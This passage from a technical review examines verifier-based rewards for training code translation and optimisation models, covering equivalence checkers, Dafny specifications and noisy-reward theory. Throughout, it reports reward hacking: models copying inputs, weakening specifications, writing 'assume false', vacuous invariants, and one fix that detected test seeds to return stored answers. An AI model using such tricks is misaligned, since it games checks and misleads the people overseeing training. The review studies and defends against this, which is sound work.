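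RustAssure represents each pair of symbolic results as graphs and counts the edits needed to turn one into the other, with zero edits counting as a match. Bai and Palit chose this method because it was simpler to build than an SMT comparison, but it is a weaker test of semantic equivalence. The graphs for x + x and 2 × x could differ although the values are always equal, so a reward based on edit distance would give higher scores to Rust code that repeats the C operation by operation. A match can also be incomplete evidence of equivalence, because KLEE reached between 72% and 96% of the Rust instructions, depending on the project and the model that wrote the translation.

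GPT-4o translated 158 of 176 functions from five C projects into Rust that compiled, and 72% of the output values matched those of the C versions. One mismatch exposed a bug in a function that decodes UTF-8 text. Given the invalid bytes C2 41, the C version returns an error code and stores the first byte, C2, but the Rust version stores 02, a half-decoded value. The project's tests missed the bug because they checked the error code but not the stored byte.

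In the two projects where Bai and Palit checked the results by hand, 8 of the 59 differences that RustAssure reported were false alarms. Symbolic execution of the GPT-4o translations took 5 to 15 hours per project on eight processor cores, so a training loop would need much shorter time limits, which would leave more checks incomplete.

According to Bai and Palit, VERT instead compiles both programs to WebAssembly, a portable low-level format, but doesn't adjust for differences between C and Rust. Kim and colleagues' refinement checker is better evidence that comparing LLVM IR can work across languages, although most of its counterexamples were false alarms.

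This approach needs a trustworthy way to convert each program to the common language. The GCC compiler uses its own intermediate language, GIMPLE. In *LLM Translation of Compiler Intermediate Representation*, Valenzuela Ramirez, Gutierrez-Gomez and colleagues (2026) trained a model to translate GIMPLE into LLVM IR. One use they suggest is running Alive2 on GCC projects. They checked the model's output with input-output tests, so if those tests missed a translation mistake, Alive2 could give a valid proof about the wrong program. A proof about LLVM IR also doesn't cover the later translation to machine code. Berger, Briles and colleagues address that step for one family of processors in *Translation Validation for LLVM's AArch64 Backend*.

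### A validator as the reward

In 2026, Fang, Kang and colleagues, in *LLM-VeriOpt*, used Alive2's verdicts to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO. The model optimises LLVM IR and does not translate between languages. It learns from instcombine, the part of LLVM that replaces short sequences of instructions with cheaper ones. The reward for each attempt is:

```
r = t × (1 + a × (1 + m)) + b

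t = 1 if the answer follows the requested format, otherwise 0
a = 1 if Alive2 proves it equivalent to the input, otherwise 0
m = 1 if it is identical to instcombine's version, otherwise 0
b = similarity to instcombine's version, from 0 to 1
```

The similarity score, BLEU, measures how much text two programs share. The formula gives four levels of reward:

| Answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| Wrong format | b |
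| Right format, but not proved equivalent | 1 + b |
| Proved equivalent, but different from instcombine's version | 2 + b |
| Identical to instcombine's version | 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 |

A wrong program that closely resembles instcombine's version (b = 0.95) earns 1.95, while a proved program that looks quite different (b = 0.5) earns 2.5. An unproved program can never outscore a proved one, because b reaches 1 only for an exact match, and the training data contains only functions for which Alive2 could prove instcombine's version correct. But when Alive2 proves none of the attempts in a group correct, GRPO reinforces those most similar to instcombine's output, even if they are wrong.

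The similarity score was meant to give the model something to learn from when proofs were rare, but training still often collapsed when Fang and colleagues applied GRPO directly to the original model, because most attempts failed Alive2's check. They then used the failed attempts and Alive2's error messages as supervised training examples to teach the model to write a first attempt, predict Alive2's result and correct any mistake. After that, they applied GRPO again.

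During this second round, the model also earned a reward of up to 1 for predicting the verdict on its first attempt. It got the full point if it and Alive2 both accepted the code. If both rejected it, the reward was between 0.5 and 1, depending on how closely the predicted error message matched the real one. The model could have earned the full point by writing bad code on purpose and predicting the error message exactly, but exact predictions were hard, so training favoured getting the code right the first time.

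A last stage rewarded speed. Let u be the estimated speedup over the unoptimised input, U a cap on the speedup that counts, and γ a constant above 1:

```
r = 0                                   if not proved equivalent, or u ≤ 1
r = min(1, (u − 1) / (U − 1)) ^ γ       otherwise
```

For example, with U = 3 and γ = 2, a program that is twice as fast earns 0.25, and one that is three times as fast earns 1.

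On 4,386 test functions, Alive2 proved 89.9% of the final model's outputs correct. Another 5.4% changed the program's behaviour, 3.0% were not valid code, and 1.5% were inconclusive. The optimised code was 2.30 times as fast as the input, based on summed instruction costs, compared with 2.39 times for instcombine. The model's version was better than instcombine's for 20.1% of functions and worse for 22.6%.

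The rate of inconclusive results is low partly because the team excluded functions longer than 2,048 tokens and functions for which Alive2 could not verify instcombine's own version. Unfiltered code would likely produce more inconclusive results. Fang and colleagues also found a couple of test cases where Alive2's verdict was wrong, probably because of its limited analysis of loops.

### The incentive to change nothing

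Any program is equivalent to itself, so a model can pass an equivalence check by returning its input. The verification rate alone would therefore have made the original, untrained Qwen model look capable. Alive2 verified 73.2% of its outputs, but 56.8% of all its outputs were copies of the input. Only 16.4% were both correct and different from the input, and 1.2% were faster.

Under the first LLM-VeriOpt formula, an unchanged copy of the input earns 2 + b, more than any failed attempt to improve the code. The extra reward for matching instcombine counters this incentive to copy, and the speed reward removes it by giving copies 0. After training, only 1.5% of outputs were copies.

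Copying the input program unchanged earns more in a study of assembly code, the readable form of machine instructions. *Improving Assembly Code Performance with Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) describes training a 7-billion-parameter model to speed up programs that GCC had already optimised. Each program had about nine tests. An attempt that failed any test earned 0, and one that passed them all earned a reward equal to its speedup, so a copy earned about 1. Trying for a speedup of 1.5 has a higher expected reward than copying only if the attempt succeeds more than two thirds of the time.

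Training still improved the model, which then passed every test on 96.0% of programs, with an average speedup of 1.47. A later version of the paper, *SuperCoder* (Wei, Suresh and colleagues, 2025), reports 95.0% and 1.46, averaged over five runs. The all-or-nothing reward did not cause training to collapse, perhaps because the original model already passed every test on 61.4% of the programs.

Comparing 96% with LLM-VeriOpt's 90% does not show which method is better, because the tasks differ and passing nine tests is weaker evidence than a proof. Even if those nine tests were random, a program that passed them all could still fail on up to 28% of inputs. Wei and colleagues used tests because existing equivalence checkers for assembly could not handle their programs' control flow. Fang and colleagues point to an earlier system, LLM-Vectorizer, where formal verification refuted many programs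 that had passed their tests.

Some unwanted changes could pass both tests and a solver. Wei and colleagues had Claude Opus 4, which they had not trained, optimise the same kind of code, then sorted its changes into categories. One category was removing stack canaries, values that let a program detect certain buffer overflows and stop. Removing them saves time, so a reward for speed encourages it. A check that the assembly refines the C source would also allow it, because a buffer overflow is undefined behaviour in C.

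A translation agent can write unsafe Rust that follows the original C pointer by pointer. Such code compiles to LLVM IR close to that of the C, so a solver is more likely to prove it correct than to prove a version rewritten with Rust's own types. A reward based only on proofs would therefore favour translations that keep the memory risks of C. The developer can prevent this by also limiting unsafe code.

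### How to reward "unknown"

A timeout doesn't show whether a translation is right or wrong, but the training algorithm still needs a reward for that attempt. LLM-VeriOpt's formula sets a to 0 for inconclusive results, the same as for wrong programs. The next table compares other options on a GRPO group in which the solver proves three attempts correct, refutes two and times out on three. Proved attempts get a reward of 1 and refuted attempts get 0.

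| Treatment of "unknown" | Proved | Unknown | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as a refutation (0) | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 |
| Half credit (0.5) | +1.12 | −0.16 | −1.44 |
| Left out of the group | +0.82 | none | −1.22 |
| Same as a proof (1) | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1.73 |

**Giving full credit** is the most dangerous choice because a model can then earn the reward by writing code that the solver cannot handle, for example by adding a long loop or multiplying variables unnecessarily. A hard-coded program that the solver would otherwise refute could pass this way.

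**Leaving unknown results out** avoids pushing the model directly towards or away from those attempts. But a wrong program still does better if the solver times out than if the solver refutes it, because a timeout avoids the −1.22. **Half credit** has a similar problem, and it also fails when no attempt has a proof. For example, if the solver times out on one attempt and refutes the other seven, GRPO reinforces the unknown attempt as strongly as if the solver had proved it equivalent.

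Treating a solver result of "unknown" as failure is the safest choice against gaming, but it penalizes correct translations that are hard to prove. Longer time limits help only a little. Liao and colleagues note that in the original Alive2 study, raising the limit from one minute to five gave less than 5% more results.

The developer can reduce these false rejects by screening tasks before training. For each source function, the solver can try to prove that the source is equivalent to a translation people have already checked, or at least to the compiler's optimised version. If the solver fails, later timeouts probably reflect the function more than the agent's work, and differential testing is a better basis for the reward. If it succeeds, the developer has more reason to count a timeout as a failure, although a correct translation written in a different style may still be too hard to prove.

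Unless code the solver cannot settle gets full credit, training makes the model more likely to write code the solver can prove. Over many updates, this steers the model towards short functions with few loops and little use of memory, and towards translations that keep the structure of the source. This can be useful when unproven code would be rejected anyway. LLM-VeriOpt keeps the original code whenever Alive2 cannot prove the new version, so a model that writes provable code gets more of its work accepted. A team moving a C program to Rust in stages could likewise keep each C function until it has a proof for the Rust version. But if the team wants idiomatic Rust, its programmers may prefer to maintain a version that is harder to prove.

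Refutations are easier to use because each one comes with an input. The harness can run both compiled programs on that input and give a reward of 0 only if they behave differently, which guards against false alarms like those in Kim and colleagues' study. It can then run the other attempts in the group on the same input, including those where the solver timed out.

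## Rewarding proofs against a specification

An equivalence checker compares the target program with the source, while a program verifier tries to prove that a program meets a specification on every permitted input. The specification is a formal statement of what the program must guarantee. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, while Verus verifies Rust programs and Nagini verifies Python programs. Such a proof can be as strong as an equivalence proof, but only if the specification captures what the source program does.

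### What a verifier checks

This Dafny method computes the minute number from the earlier example by repeated subtraction:

```
method Minute(t: int) returns (m: int)
  requires t >= 0                                // specification
  ensures 60 * m <= t < 60 * m + 60              // specification
{
  m := 0;
  var rest := t;
  while rest >= 60
    invariant t == 60 * m + rest && rest >= 0    // proof annotation
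  {
    rest := rest - 60;
    m := m + 1;
  }
}
```

The `requires` line is a precondition, which the caller must meet. The `ensures` line is a postcondition, which the method must then guarantee. The invariant has no effect when the program runs, but the verifier needs it to reason about a loop that can repeat any number of times. From the code, specification and annotations, Dafny generates proof obligations and passes them to an SMT solver:

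- The invariant holds before the loop, when `m` is 0 and `rest` equals `t`.
- Each repetition preserves it, because taking 60 from `rest` and adding 1 to `m` leaves 60m + rest unchanged.
- The loop ends, because `rest` falls by 60 each time and never drops below zero.
- At the end `rest` is between 0 and 59, so the invariant implies the postcondition.

If you delete the invariant, Dafny rejects the method even though the code is still correct. After the loop, the solver would have only the fact that `rest` is below 60, which gives no information about `m`. A verifier can therefore wrongly reject many programs from a model that writes good code but poor annotations. But Dafny's proof covers any number of loop iterations, while Alive2's covers only up to a fixed number.

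### Three ways to cheat

A program that always returns 0 is wrong for every time from 60 seconds upwards. With the body `m := 0;`, any one of these changes would make it pass:

```
ensures 0 <= m                        // weakens the guarantee
requires 0 <= t < 60                  // excludes the hard inputs
assume 60 * m <= t < 60 * m + 60;     // assumes the conclusion
```

The first two lines replace parts of the specification. The third goes into the body, where `assume` makes the solver treat a statement as true without proof.

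*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains agents with a reward that guards against all three. An audit extracts the specification from each submitted program and compares it, clause by clause, with the original. It allows formatting changes but rejects any added, dropped or altered clause. The audit also searches for assumptions, axioms, unfinished proofs and instructions to skip part of the program, and allows only those that were already in the task.

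One of their logs shows why the audit has to overrule the verifier. The task required a method that, given x and y more than 2 apart, returns a whole number whose square lies strictly between them. No such number exists for 4 and 8. The model recognised this and wrote `assume false`, which makes any statement provable, and Dafny reported success. The solution would have earned the top score of 3, but the audit gave it −3. In its next turn, the model considered whether a plain `assume` would pass the check.

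The audit's specification check is more dependable than its search for forbidden constructs because the check compares the submission with a known original. The search finds only the constructs on its list, so a developer has to update the list for each verifier and perhaps for each new version.

### Credit for part of a proof

A reward for full proofs alone gives GRPO nothing to learn from when every attempt in a group fails. Ma, Zhang and colleagues therefore gave credit for the share of obligations that the verifier could prove. They sorted obligations into five categories: postconditions, preconditions, safety (such as array bounds), invariants and termination. If a task has N obligations in a category and the verifier reports e failures there, the obligation ratio Ω is:

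```
r = max(0, N − e) / N                         for each category
Ω = sum of (weight × r) / sum of weights      over categories with N > 0
```

When the agent writes both code and proof, postconditions have a weight of 1, preconditions and safety 0.5, and invariants and termination 0.25. Suppose a task has two postconditions and three safety obligations, and a program fails only one postcondition. Its ratio is (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) / 1.5, or about 0.67. A program that doesn't compile gets 0.

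The environment fixes N before the agent starts. Otherwise, an agent could raise its ratio by adding easy obligations, such as the invariant `true`, which every loop satisfies. The full score is:

```
score = Ω
        + 2   if the program verifies and passes the audit
        − 1   if the specification has changed
        − 3   if the program assumes something it should prove
```

| Submission | Score |
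|---|---|
| Full proof, specification unchanged | 2 to 3 |
| Honest but incomplete proof | 0 to 1 |
| Verifies, but with a changed specification | −1 to 0 |
| No submission | −1.5 |
| Assumes what it should prove | −2 or lower |

The bonus of 2 reduces a problem with partial credit that test-based rewards also have. In the earlier group of eight, the plain pass rate gave the one correct attempt an advantage of +1.34 and each of the three nearly correct ones +0.87. With the bonus, these advantages become +2.44 and +0.13, so the correct attempt now outweighs the three nearly correct ones combined.

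Partial credit can still favour the wrong program when no attempt verifies. In another log, the task was to find the first two numbers in an array that add up to a target. The agent first tried a method that works only on sorted arrays. Its loop invariant required i < j, but the loop could end only when i ≥ j. After the loop, the verifier assumed both, and since anything follows from a contradiction, it counted the postconditions as proved. The verifier reported that the invariant failed, but the fixed counts didn't include that failure, so the program got a ratio of 1. The agent's later, correct program lacked invariants and got only 0.67.

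By the same logic, an agent could probably earn a ratio of 1 on many tasks by writing a loop with the invariant `false`. Training did not settle on such programs, presumably because full proofs became common and scored much higher. On harder tasks, it would be safer to withhold credit for any postcondition whose proof relies on a failed invariant.

### What the reward achieved

Agents had up to 20 turns to run the verifier, read its errors, execute code and submit. In the annotation repair task, they received correct code and had to write only the proof. In the code generation task, they received only the specification and had to write the code and the proof. The next table gives the share of unseen tasks that a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model solved from DafnyBench, a collection of Dafny programs written by people.

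| Training | Annotation repair | Code generation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 66.1% |
| Imitating reference proofs | 60.9% | 53.2% |
| Pass-or-fail reward | 75.2% | 71.0% |
| Obligation-based reward | 76.7% | 93.5% |

On code generation, the agent trained with the obligation-based reward solved about 28 more of the 124 tasks than the agent trained with the pass-or-fail reward. On annotation repair, it solved only about two more of the 129 tasks, although the reward there included an extra source of partial credit. For this credit, the environment took invariants and other annotations from a reference proof, hid them from the agent, and checked whether the agent's own annotations were strong enough to prove them. After the team removed the hidden annotations that needed no proof work, most DafnyBench tasks had none left.

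The code generation result also includes help from a second model. Ma, Zhang and colleagues first trained a model to repair annotations and froze it, then used it to rewrite the annotations in each submission. The agent kept the higher of the scores before and after the rewrite. In the array example, the repair model added the missing invariants, which raised the score from 0.67 to 3. Without the repair model, the agent solved 88.7% of the tasks, still well above the result for the agent trained with the pass-or-fail reward, even though that agent had help from its own frozen model.

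All the trained results are somewhat inflated because the team picked each run's best checkpoint using the same tasks on which it reports results. But every method had this advantage, and it is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 20 points.

A training step took about an hour on 32 GPUs. Updating the model took more than half of that time, so running the verifier took less than half. Each check had a time limit of 30 seconds in Dafny and 90 seconds in Nagini, and a timeout counted as a failure. This approach is much more practical for training than Trivet's agent-written proofs, although the tasks differ.

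### When the specification is too weak

The audit keeps an agent from changing the specification, but it doesn't check whether the original was any good. Tan (2026) describes training against poor specifications in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, an MIT thesis on Dafny and Lean. In the first Dafny experiment, training raised the average reward on unseen tasks from 2.2% to 58.1%. Some of that reward was partial credit for programs that compiled but didn't verify. Inspection of a few tasks showed that many successful programs contained barely any code.

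In one task, the specification required only that the result not be negative, so the model returned 0. In another, the specification included a helper function that computed the answer, and the model called it. Both programs would pass the audit, because neither changes the specification. Dafny lets a developer mark such a helper as `ghost`, which makes it available for proofs but not for running code, so the model has to write its own version.

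Tan then had a language model rate 2,334 Dafny tasks and kept the 1,149 whose specifications seemed faithful and hard to exploit. Training on these was much harder, with the reward peaking at 24.7% and ending at 9.7%. A later system, which could make up to four attempts using the verifier's errors, ended at 31.1%, but it also used a larger model and a different reward, so Tan does not credit the improvement to the feedback. In the logs from unseen tasks, 87 of 90 successes came on the first attempt. After a failed attempt in training, the model often submitted an almost empty program instead of repairing the proof.

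The danger is greater when the model writes the specification itself. *Re:Form* (Yan, Che and colleagues, 2025) trained models of up to 14 billion parameters to add specifications to Dafny code. When the models were rewarded for specifications that Dafny could verify, the verification rate rose, but the quality of the specifications kept falling because the models learned to leave out anything difficult to prove.

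The team added a reward for specifications at least as strong as a reference. With P for preconditions and Q for postconditions, Dafny had to prove both of these statements:

```
P_reference ⇒ P_model
P_reference ⇒ (Q_model ⇒ Q_reference)
```

The first test prevents the model from writing a precondition that excludes inputs the reference allows. The second prevents it from writing a postcondition weaker than the reference's. For the `Minute` method, a postcondition of `0 <= m` fails the second test because it doesn't imply the reference's postcondition, 60m ≤ t < 60m + 60. The code must also verify against the new specification, since a postcondition of `false` implies every other postcondition and would pass the second test.

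This stopped the decline in quality but slightly lowered the verification rate. On 300 harder programs built by combining several functions, the 14-billion-parameter model produced verified specifications for 14.0%, up from 8.3% before reinforcement learning. However, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the reference specifications for the training data, so a specification that matches one may still be incomplete.

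A specification can also be missing. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, reproduced an existing system that writes Python by way of Dafny. On HumanEval, Dafny accepted 99.1% of its programs, but 94.7% of the accepted ones had no postcondition. Dafny had checked that these programs were well formed and terminated, but not that they returned the right answers. A developer should therefore report what the specifications require as well as how many programs verify.

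### Finding a specification for legacy code

Most legacy programs have no formal specification, and writing one by hand is slow. Yan and colleagues cite an estimate of 220 hours for two computer scientists to specify 50 beginner-level programs. A model can write specifications faster, but somebody still has to check them.

*An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026) tested specifications that models wrote for existing C functions. The models preserved the intended behaviour in 92% of the pre- and postconditions they wrote, but only 31.4% of the results verified, partly because a verifier also needs annotations to complete a proof. The 8% that did not preserve the intended behaviour may matter more for a reward, because a verifier using a wrong specification can reject correct translations and accept faulty ones.

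A model that reads the source code can also copy the code's bugs into the specification. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) gave models faulty programs and examined specifications that wrongly allowed the faults. In two sets of cases, GPT-5.4-mini wrote 17 and 21 specifications that followed the faulty code, compared with 12 and 13 that were only too weak. Copied bugs are a problem only if the translation is supposed to fix them, so the developer has to decide whether it should before asking a model for a specification.

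In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) built specifications and proofs for 500 real bug reports and feature requests from Python projects to measure how much a good specification helps. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 95.1% of these issues when given a correct specification, compared with 85.0% without one. When the agent had to write its own specification, it did no better than with none. Only 56% of its specifications passed an audit, and the most common fault was that they covered only part of the required behaviour.

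Several of their checks would also work for a translation project. In one, the code from before the fix had to fail verification, which showed that the specification excluded the bug. In another, most mutants of the correct code had to fail too. Language models also tried to write wrong programs that would pass verification.

The source program can also serve as the oracle for testing a specification. Vempaty and colleagues recommend Post2Exe, which turns a postcondition into a program and runs it on right and wrong outputs. For an input of 150, the old Python function returns 2, so the specification must accept 2 and should reject 3. The weak postcondition `0 <= m` accepts both. This checks only the inputs and outputs somebody tries, but it can eliminate many bad specifications before training.

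### Proving that code and specification match

Zeng, Che and colleagues (2026), in *VeriEquivBench*, use Dafny to check a specification in both directions. For a program f and a specification Spec(x, y), which states whether y is an acceptable output for the input x, the two conditions are:

```
1.  Spec(x, f(x))                for every permitted x
2.  Spec(x, y) ⇒ y = f(x)        for every permitted x and every y
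```

Ordinary verification establishes only condition 1, that the code meets its specification. Suppose a function returns the larger of a and b, but its specification requires only a result of at least a. The function meets this specification, so condition 1 holds. But for a = 3 and b = 5, the function returns 5 and the specification also allows 3, so condition 2 fails.

Many published specifications fail this test. Both conditions held for 76.22% of the programs in one earlier Dafny benchmark, 61.29% in another and 43.09% in DafnyBench. An earlier review had found problems in 10% of 50 programs with expert-written specifications, and Zeng and colleagues found errors or ambiguities in nine more. One of the nine, a method that swaps the first and last elements of an array, had no clause requiring the array's length to stay the same.

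The programs counted in the training experiment's 93.5% provably meet their specifications, but more than half of DafnyBench's specifications failed to determine a unique result. Some may be deliberately open-ended. For example, a specification for a search function may allow any matching position, and would then fail condition 2 without being wrong.

A model can game the two-way check if it writes both the code and the specification. On new problems, GPT-5 had the highest rate of meeting both conditions, at 2.65%, but many of its solutions paired a simplified program with an equally simplified specification, so the two matched each other but not the request.

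Translation removes this option because the source program is fixed. If condition 2 holds for the source program S, and a verifier proves that the target T meets the same specification, then Spec(x, T(x)) holds and T(x) must equal S(x). Nobody has to compare the two programs directly, which could help when their structures are too different for a solver. However, the developer first needs a trustworthy version of the source in a language the verifier supports, which itself requires a translation.

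### From the verified program to the shipped one

A proof applies to the exact program that the verifier checked. If developers ship a different one, the proof supports it only as far as the two agree. Ma, Mikek and colleagues state that, in their benchmark, a verified model of a fix guarantees a working patch only if the patch is equivalent to the model. They checked their own models by running each one, or a Python version of it, alongside the real function on at least 100,000 generated inputs. Agents wrote the Python versions for languages that could not run the models directly, and the researchers considered these versions the weakest part of the process.

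Ma, Zhang and colleagues asked agents for both a verified Nagini model of a fix and a patch to the actual project, which they graded with hidden tests. The share of models that verified peaked at 88.1%, and the share of patches that passed peaked at 72.5%, at different points in training. In the final evaluation, 95 of 109 models verified and 79 patches passed, so at least 16 issues had a valid proof but a patch that failed its tests.

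The share of working patches rose during training, from 59.6%, but the reward also paid for passing the hidden tests, so the proofs may not have caused the improvement. In a run without the frozen assistant, the share of models that verified peaked at 89.9%, but the share of working patches showed no clear upward trend.

A valid proof can accompany a faulty translation. In Dafny, the body `m := t / 60;` meets the `Minute` postcondition even for negative times, because Dafny's integer division rounds down when the divisor is positive. An agent could prove this and then submit the same expression, `t / 60`, in Rust. That is translation B from earlier, which is wrong for negative times.

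Compiling the verified program directly avoids writing this second version by hand. Vempaty and colleagues' system writes Dafny and uses Dafny's compiler to produce Rust. Even so, 11.48% of the verified programs failed hidden tests on one benchmark and 14.82% on another. If the compiler and tests were right, the specifications had missed part of what the tasks required. Compiled Rust may also be harder to maintain than hand-written Rust.

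Verus narrows the gap further by verifying Rust code itself, so a Rust translation can carry its specification and annotations in the same files that developers compile and ship. The proof still depends on any functions whose behaviour Verus assumes without proof, so the audit has to restrict those too. Models have also had less training on Verus than on Dafny. The agent trained on Dafny verified 36.6% of a set of short Verus programs, up from 17.2% before training. It verified 92.4% of similar programs in Dafny.

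## Choosing the checks and measuring their errors

Every check described so far accepts some wrong translations, rejects some right ones, or takes too long to run on every attempt. A developer has to combine the checks so that the remaining errors do little harm in training. The harm depends on how often wrong translations earn a reward and whether the model can learn to repeat them.

### How many rewarded translations are wrong

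Suppose 20% of a model's attempts are right. The check passes all of these, and it also passes 10% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, 200 right and 80 wrong translations earn a reward, so about 29% of the rewarded attempts are wrong. In general, if p is the share of attempts that are right, f the false accept rate and n the false reject rate:

```
wrong share of rewards = f × (1 − p) / (f × (1 − p) + (1 − n) × p)
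```

The next table gives this share for three checks that never reject a right translation:

| Attempts that are right | f = 10% | f = 1% | f = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 29% | 4% | 0.4% |
| 5% | 66% | 16% | 2% |
| 1% | 91% | 50% | 9% |

False accepts make up a larger share of rewards on hard tasks. If 5% of attempts are right and the developer wants at most 5% of rewards to go to wrong attempts, the check can pass only about one in 360 wrong attempts.

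The wrong share falls as the model improves, if f stays the same. But a better model's mistakes can be harder to catch. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that, without reference answers, caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers and 17% of a strong model's.

### What the theory predicts

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, treat a check as a channel that randomly corrupts the true verdict. On average, a right attempt earns 1 − n and a wrong one earns f. GRPO subtracts the group mean, so what matters for learning is the difference between the two:

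```
J = (1 − n) − f = 1 − f − n
```

In the opening example, J is 0.9. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) worked out in *Rate or Fate?* that, over a long training run, right answers gradually take over if J is positive and wrong answers take over if it is negative. If J is zero, the model drifts. Noise that leaves J positive slows training but doesn't change the outcome. The team tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Python, using artificially corrupted rewards. Accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

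According to this theory, a model can learn even when most of its rewards are wrong. When 1% of attempts are right and f is 10%, 91% of rewards go to wrong programs. In a large group, right attempts still have an average advantage of +2.86, while wrong ones average −0.03 because they pass too rarely for their rewards to offset their failures. Learning is much slower than J alone would lead one to expect, because GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which the extra passes increase. The gap between the average advantages of right and wrong attempts is 71% smaller than with a perfect check, compared with the 10% expected from J.

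The prediction changes if the errors aren't random. Suppose the 10% of wrong attempts that pass are all the same program, such as the version of `minute` that rounds negative times the wrong way. The values of f, n and J are the same as before, but this program passes every time. It gets an advantage of +2.86, like the correct translation, and is about ten times as common. Rad and colleagues showed that when several right answers compete, training converges on the one that was most common at the start. GRPO uses only the rewards, so by the same mathematics this wrong program should replace the correct one.

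Experiments disagree on how much harm random errors do. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026), code-generation scores stayed within one percentage point of the clean result at noise rates up to 20%, and within about two points at 30%, although the confidence intervals allow larger losses. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* reports that noise reduced accuracy on school mathematics, and that many more attempts per problem did not close the gap. The type of error also matters. In two runs that Gupta and Joshi describe, both with a J of 0.3, the final score was 14.6 when most errors were false accepts and 16.0 when most were false rejects, compared with 20.8 for clean rewards.

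If a developer knows the error rates, a correction can undo the average effect of random noise. Cai and colleagues' backward correction replaces each reward r with:

```
corrected r = (r − f) / J
```

The corrected reward averages 1 for right attempts and 0 for wrong ones. The correction has to come after GRPO's normalisation, which would otherwise cancel it. With real checkers, corrections by Cai and colleagues raised scores by 1.2 to 2.8 points. *Noise-corrected GRPO* also estimates how often rewards flip before correcting for it. But these formulas give the same corrected reward to any two programs that pass, so they can't separate a correct translation from a wrong one that the tests always accept.

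### Errors that repeat

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted repeatable errors in a checker for sums of decimal numbers. The checker that accepted any answer containing the word "python" ruined the model, as described earlier. The model wrote code it couldn't run and made up the output. A checker that accepted any answer containing "Certainly" did less damage. The model added the word but still did the arithmetic, and its accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% for a clean checker.

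To predict which outcome a flaw will produce, Egashira and colleagues use a true checker to calculate the average advantage of the attempts that trigger it. If this average is positive, the rewarded habit tends to appear in good attempts, and accuracy usually levels off. If it is negative and the habit is already common, accuracy collapses. By this reasoning, a rounding error in an otherwise careful translation should do less damage than an empty function body, though the model would still learn both.

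Tolerances can have the same effect. When the checker accepted answers close to the true value, nearly every attempt passed by about step 50 and training stalled. Accepting only answers on one side of the true value halved the range that passed but made the final result worse, apparently because the model learned to overestimate or underestimate. These tolerances were 10% and 100%, far looser than the one in a million used for the C-to-Rust re-tests, but anyone designing a numerical reward should still check whether errors lean one way.

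Results with real test suites are more reassuring. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 Python problems with two rewards. One used the original tests, about three per problem, and the other used about a hundred extra tests per problem. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but on new problems the two trained models differed by only 0.20 points, and a difference of more than 0.75 was unlikely. The share of rewards going to false accepts didn't grow over 400 training steps, and the untrained model already made the same mistakes.

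The two experiments' results probably differ because of how widely each flaw applied. Egashira's trigger words worked on every problem, so using them was always rewarded. Zhang's gaps were specific to particular problems, so a mistake that passed on one seldom helped on another. In translation, a single gap can easily cover many tasks. If a developer generates every test suite with the same script and the script never produces a negative number, translating Python's `//` as Rust's `/` passes every suite. Zhang's models were also small and trained only briefly, so the result doesn't show that larger models would not exploit such gaps.

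### Measuring false accepts

Developers can start measuring a check's errors before training. Zhang drew 16 attempts per problem from the untrained model and ran the passing ones on the extra tests, which flagged 77 of the 250 problems. During training, 45.9% of rewarded attempts on the flagged problems failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the rest. According to Gupta and Joshi, repairing the 18 worst test suites would remove about half of the false accepts. The method gives little information about problems the model rarely passes, because a problem with four passing attempts and no errors could still have a true error rate of 60%.

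Besides planting faults in the translated program to test the test suite, as described earlier, a developer can corrupt correct outputs to test the grader. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) did this for 40 scientific tasks by scaling the outputs, shuffling them or adding noise. Five graders accepted clearly wrong results. One checked only the number of rows and the minimum value in each table, so it missed other values that had become NaN. AI agents that had tried to cheat on these tasks had found none of the five flaws. For a translation reward, the developer can corrupt the C program's recorded outputs and check that the harness reports every difference.

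The most direct way to measure a check's errors during training is to run a stronger check on a random sample of rewarded attempts. Rajan did this for bug fixes that had passed their tests and become training data for a published coding agent. He ran 873 of them beside the reference fix, and 19.4% behaved differently on a case described in the bug report. A language model reviewed these differences and judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong fixes, compared with 5.4% in a second set of training data and 2.3% in a third. One wrong fix in the first set detected the test's random seeds and returned stored answers. This audit is easier for translation because the source program serves as the oracle.

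A sample of 300 rewarded attempts is enough to be useful. If the stronger check finds no wrong ones, the rule of three puts the wrong share below about 1%. If it finds 12, the estimate is 4%, with a 95% interval from about 2% to 7%. Both figures count only the errors that the stronger check can detect. To calculate f as well, the developer has to check a sample of the rejected attempts for false rejects, because f depends on how many of all attempts are right.

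People should read the cases where the checks disagree, because the stronger check can also be wrong. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded attempts that had failed the extra tests. Early rules classed 68.84% of them as truly wrong code, but the figure fell to 47.57% after further human rulings on faulty tests and invalid inputs. Rajan's 6.9% also depends on the reviewer. Both models called 6.4% of cases wrong, at least one called 10.5% wrong, and no person labelled the cases. Language models were less reliable when they wrote new tests. Of 105 such tests, 61.9% failed on the correct fix. When a model judged whether a test blocked a particular cheat, it was right only about half the time in cases that running the test could settle.

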